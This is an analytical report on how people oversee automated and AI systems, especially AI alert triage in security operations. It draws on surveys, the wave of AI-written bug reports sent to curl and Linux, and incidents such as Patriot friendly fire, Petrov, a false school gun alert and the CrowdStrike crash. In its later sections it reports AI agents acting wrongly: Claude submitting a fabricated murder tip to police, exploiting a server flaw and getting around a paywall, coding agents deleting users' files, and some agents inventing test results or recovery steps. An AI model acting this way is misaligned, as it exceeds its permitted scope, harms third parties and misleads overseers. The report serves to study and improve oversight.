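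The rise from 45% to 63% could reflect wider use rather than worse tools. Over the same year, the share of respondents who actively used AI in security rose from 50% to 78%, so more of them had a chance to see it fail. All 536 respondents came from organisations that use AI or plan to, so the 78% is a poor estimate for organisations in general.

Respondents' confidence in AI working without human review varied by task: 49% were confident in it to classify threats, 37% to triage alerts and 30% to confirm that a threat is real. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since triage requires judging whether a threat is real. In *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley told Help Net Security that people should verify an output in proportion to the harm a mistake would do. By that rule, an AI's decision to dismiss an alert deserves more checking than it usually gets.

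Self-reports can't show how often AI is wrong. About a third of Bromiley's respondents said AI had never misled their team. Some probably have good tools or check carefully, but a team that believed a false "harmless" verdict and never found the attacker would give the same answer. Only 25% of respondents track *recall*, the share of real threats that the AI catches, so most have no figure to check their impression against.

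Half of the 57 senior leaders in a parallel survey reported a formal programme for managing AI risks, compared with 36% of practitioners who answered the same question. The leaders may work at different organisations from the practitioners, or some of the programmes may be written down but little used.

### curl, Linux and AI-written flaw reports

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can see AI errors more clearly because they can test each reported flaw against the code. The best-known case is curl, a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting security flaws.

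In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, complained about vulnerability reports that were polite and detailed but wrong, and that language models had evidently written. A report in May 2025 described an attack through HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's main protocol, and named a function that did not exist. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated on his blog that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the security team each spent at least half an hour on every report. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 40 person-hours for every real flaw it confirmed.

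Stenberg's figures also show that most of the invalid reports were not AI slop. But well-written slop takes longer to reject than an obviously careless report.

Skilled people could already get much better results from AI. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible defects he had found with AI tools, which led the team to make about 50 corrections. Most of these fixed ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but Stenberg praised the work publicly.

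Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped that without the money, people would have less reason to send reports they hadn't checked.

Within a few months, Stenberg's complaint had changed. By April 2026, he was describing a flood of reports that took up hours of his day, but they contained much less slop and many were very good. Linux developers noticed the same shift. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said in March that AI-generated reports had recently gone from obviously poor to real and useful. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, recalled that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and roughly ten a week in 2025. In 2026 it received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Different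 people now often reported the same flaw, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

The end of curl's bounty may have discouraged some careless reports, but it can't explain the change at Linux, whose security list never paid for reports. Better models and tools are the more likely cause. The early complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often AI is wrong about software flaws today. Human attention is still scarce, because even a correct report needs someone to confirm it, then write and release a fix.

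### Where field studies and experiments agree

Both kinds of study suggest that people check more when checking is easy. Analysts accepted the Companion's evidence once they could see it in a screenshot, and the cadets in the aircraft experiment, who could also check easily, followed little of the wrong advice they were given. People in both settings also disagreed with AI alarms fairly often. The university analysts lowered eight of the Companion's 30 "malicious" verdicts, and the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial rejected some alarms, including correct ones.

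The two studies can't be compared on dismissals. Bono could count the attacks that Microsoft's analysts missed only because the trial used labels known to be false. The university analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts, which could have happened whether every verdict was right or several were wrong.

A SOC could ask analysts to reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict, but attacks are so rare that they would learn little from a small sample. In the earlier example, the system dismisses about 9,890 alerts a day, and about 10 of the day's alerts come from attacks. If analysts recheck 300 dismissals and find no attack, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of dismissals are wrong. One percent is about 99 alerts a day, far more than the 10 that come from attacks. To show with the same confidence that the system misses fewer than one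 a day, analysts would have to recheck about 30,000 dismissals, find no attack, and make no mistakes themselves.

Planting simulated attacks in the live queue takes far less work. As with the benchmark tests, about 300 varied attacks with no misses would show a miss rate below about 1%, though real attackers may use methods that nobody thought to simulate.

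## Incidents in which a person could have stopped the error

After a serious error, investigators usually try to establish who could have stopped it and how long that person had. Field studies rarely include a machine error that everyone agrees was an error, but these investigators' reports do. Some of the best-documented cases involve older software rather than language models, but the people in them had to decide whether to trust the software's output, as a SOC analyst does.

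### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots down threats. The crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded identification requests to aircraft, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

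The crew that fired at the Tornado could have held fire. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado had not answered the identification signal, probably because its transmitter had lost power, and the crew believed that a missile was heading for their radar. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the soldiers must have thought that waiting would risk their lives.

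They also had little reason to doubt the display. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley reports that the operators' training never covered this. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army placed inexperienced soldiers in key positions. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units had developed a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question".

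In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the invasion, describes the system showing incoming ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or where there was a US aircraft. The operators wondered whether the targets were real.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, by contrast, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft, although this was only about one fatal error per 20,000 flights. Friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate per flight made a large share of the engagements mistakes. The same base-rate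 problem fills a SOC's queue with false alarms.

In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, and the pilot thought the battery was an enemy one and attacked its radar. Nobody was hurt. Some accounts count this as a third attack on a friendly aircraft, although the Patriot didn't fire. The pilot, like the crews, had to act on a warning without a quick way to check it.

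Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over firing. More control would help only if operators also had better information. The board found that the friend-or-foe signals worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises, and that a battery could be almost cut off from other units' radar data. It also recommended repairing the signals, sharing more data and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor gives the crew a reason to doubt that an aircraft is hostile, and that reason doesn't depend on the Patriot's classification.

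Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. The closest equivalent in a SOC is an analyst who has a minute to approve an isolation, sees only the agent's verdict and has never heard about its known errors.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet warning system, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

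Petrov later said he had put the chances of a real attack at about even. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he knew that the system was new and still had faults. The operators watching the satellite images saw no missiles. Ground radars could have confirmed an attack only several minutes later, when the missiles came over the horizon, so he reported a false alarm before he could be certain. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

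Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked, so his character alone may not explain the difference. He had several minutes, a second source of evidence and a clear idea of what a real attack should look like. He also knew his system's weaknesses, whereas the Army had left the Patriot's weaknesses out of its training.

His reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a small real attack or believe a large false alarm. In November 1979, US warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers could not have spotted the error from the number of missiles, and discovered it by checking the radars and satellites directly. That check seems more dependable than a judgment about how an attacker would behave.

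No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have had to decide how to respond. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave many years later. The case is still good evidence that a person can reject a high-confidence warning under pressure.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, 2025

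In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers rejected a false alarm within two minutes, and the police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the sequence:

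| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

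The 16-year-old student told WMAR that about eight police cars arrived and officers got out with their guns pointed (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Only the school system's safety office was supposed to decide whether an alert was real. Principals received alerts and cancellations for information. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Enlarging it on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

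There was plenty of time to prevent this. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and another six before the first officer arrived. A member of the police department had helped to cancel the alert. But by the time the report reached the officers, it described a suspicious person with a weapon. If they didn't know it came from an Omnilert alert, they had no reason to check whether someone had already cancelled the alert.

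The software made a fairly ordinary mistake. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert, not the bag. People who looked at the picture recognised the error quickly, so better detection was not the only way to prevent the harm.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, since 15 had received this one. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same format, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The school system first responded by adding reminders to its annual training and telling administrators to contact the safety office directly. Training is worthwhile, but it depends on a frightened person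 remembering the procedure. Replacing the alert everywhere with the cancellation would be more reliable, because anyone who opened the old link would see "cancelled at 7:06" across the picture. The police could also ask whether a report came from Omnilert and check the alert's status before sending officers.

The same failure could easily happen in a SOC if a refusal does not reach everyone who can still act on the proposal. Suppose an agent proposes to isolate a server and also messages the network team about it. An analyst refuses the isolation on the agent's screen, but the message stays in the network team's queue. Ten minutes later, a technician who has seen only the message disconnects the server by hand.

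### A false tip to the Philadelphia police, 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and submitted it, and nobody had the task of reviewing its output first.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report, in which the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model couldn't have seen anyone, and the page didn't describe the killer. This is a clear hallucination, much like a fabricated check.

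Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Because the instructions banned only "destructive" submissions, the model had to judge whether a tip could do harm. An ordinary program that blocked every form submission would have removed the need for that judgment. If the test needed forms, Anthropic could have used copies of websites, where a false tip would reach nobody.

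The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so no detective saw it and questioned where it came from. The spam marking prevented any harm to the murder case, but by luck rather than oversight, and a more convincing tip might have got through. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

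The logs made it possible to discover the error and tell the police exactly what had happened, but nobody read them for ten weeks, so they were of little use as an override. An automatic notice whenever the model submitted a form to an outside website could have reached a person the same night. That would have been too late to stop the tip, but early enough to warn the police before they acted on it.

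The tip was one of several actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It has nevertheless taken the sensible precaution of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

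### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An error can also spread too quickly for anyone to review it on each machine. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and regularly receives new instructions for recognising attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty instruction file to Windows machines. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. The error did not involve AI.

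CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate, and had disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Machines that had not yet received the file were safe, but many of the others could no longer start properly, so they couldn't download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. Many organisations took days to recover.

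Two safeguards had failed before that. CrowdStrike's checking program contained a mistake too, so it approved the faulty file. Many customers had also chosen to delay new versions of Falcon so that problems would show up elsewhere first. The delay applied to the software but not to this type of file, so customers had less control than they might have thought, and anyone who relies on a veto should find out which actions it covers.

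CrowdStrike responded by adding checks, releasing such files in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and so many suddenly going offline would have been hard to miss. The disadvantage is that the other 99% of machines get protection an hour later, which matters if the file is meant to stop an attack that is already spreading.

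Staged release would help in the same way if an AI agent mistook a common program for malware and started deleting it everywhere. It would help much less if the agent wrongly judged a threat harmless. A machine with an undetected intruder keeps running normally, so the first stage would look like a success.

### Agents that damage files

Agents that write software have produced many smaller incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most (205) came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws.

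Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction. It labelled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Some of the errors were small misunderstandings with large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for a user's home directory, and deleted the whole directory. Another had instructions to delete only the files it had created, but deleted all of the project's code.

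Zhong and colleagues traced 105 of the 290 reports partly to the way users review an agent's actions. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; a few involved both. Many also had other causes, such as a wrong action by the model or a safeguard that didn't work, so careful review might not have prevented all 80 incidents. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers who saw every request let most of the dangerous commands through.

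Some permission requests don't give the user enough information to recognize the harm. A request might show only "python3 setup.py", a routine command that starts a program, and not the harmful things the program does. In another example, Codex asked to run a dense script that changed one word in a file. The user could approve it together with all future uses of the same editing command, including much more harmful ones.

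People also couldn't rely on the agent to tell them what it had done. In 68% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but it was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known.

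The team's remedy is a file system called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It asks the user beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. The agent can also see what each command changed. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

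Showing the user a list of file changes at the end seems better than asking about every command, because the user sees the actual changes instead of guessing at them. But somebody still has to read the list, and a tired user may also accept it without looking. This method also works only for files, not for actions such as disconnecting a server or emailing customers.

### Why cases don't show how often overrides fail

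A successful override usually leaves nothing to investigate, so it is less likely than a failed one to lead to an official inquiry. Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s. In Iraq, Riggs saw crews deal with false targets. Patriots fired at only two friendly aircraft, so crews or their equipment must have rejected the other false targets. Nobody seems to have published a count of these rejections.

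In the Baltimore case, the Banner reports that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. The reviewers had apparently handled nearly all the others without trouble, and one failure made the news. That doesn't prove they were always right. If they had cancelled an alert about a real gun that was never fired, there might be no record of the mistake.

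The 290 file-damage reports have the same limitation. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them (28%), but Anthropic found that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. If users of other products behave similarly, automatic approval is hardly more common in the reports than in ordinary use, and the 28% is little evidence that it is especially dangerous. The comparison is rough, since the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. Users who turn off the checks may also give their agents longer or riskier tasks. To find out whether automatic approval raises the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

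Companies also decide which incidents become public. The public knows about the false tip in Philadelphia because Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found. In October 2026 the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Such a rule may make more failures public, but it would probably miss cases in which an analyst refused a bad action and nothing happened.

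Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation about dangerous situations, including many that ended without an accident. A SOC could keep a similar record of every action that an analyst refuses or reverses, the reason, and whether later evidence showed that the analyst was right. This record would include both successful and mistaken overrides, but would miss errors that nobody noticed.
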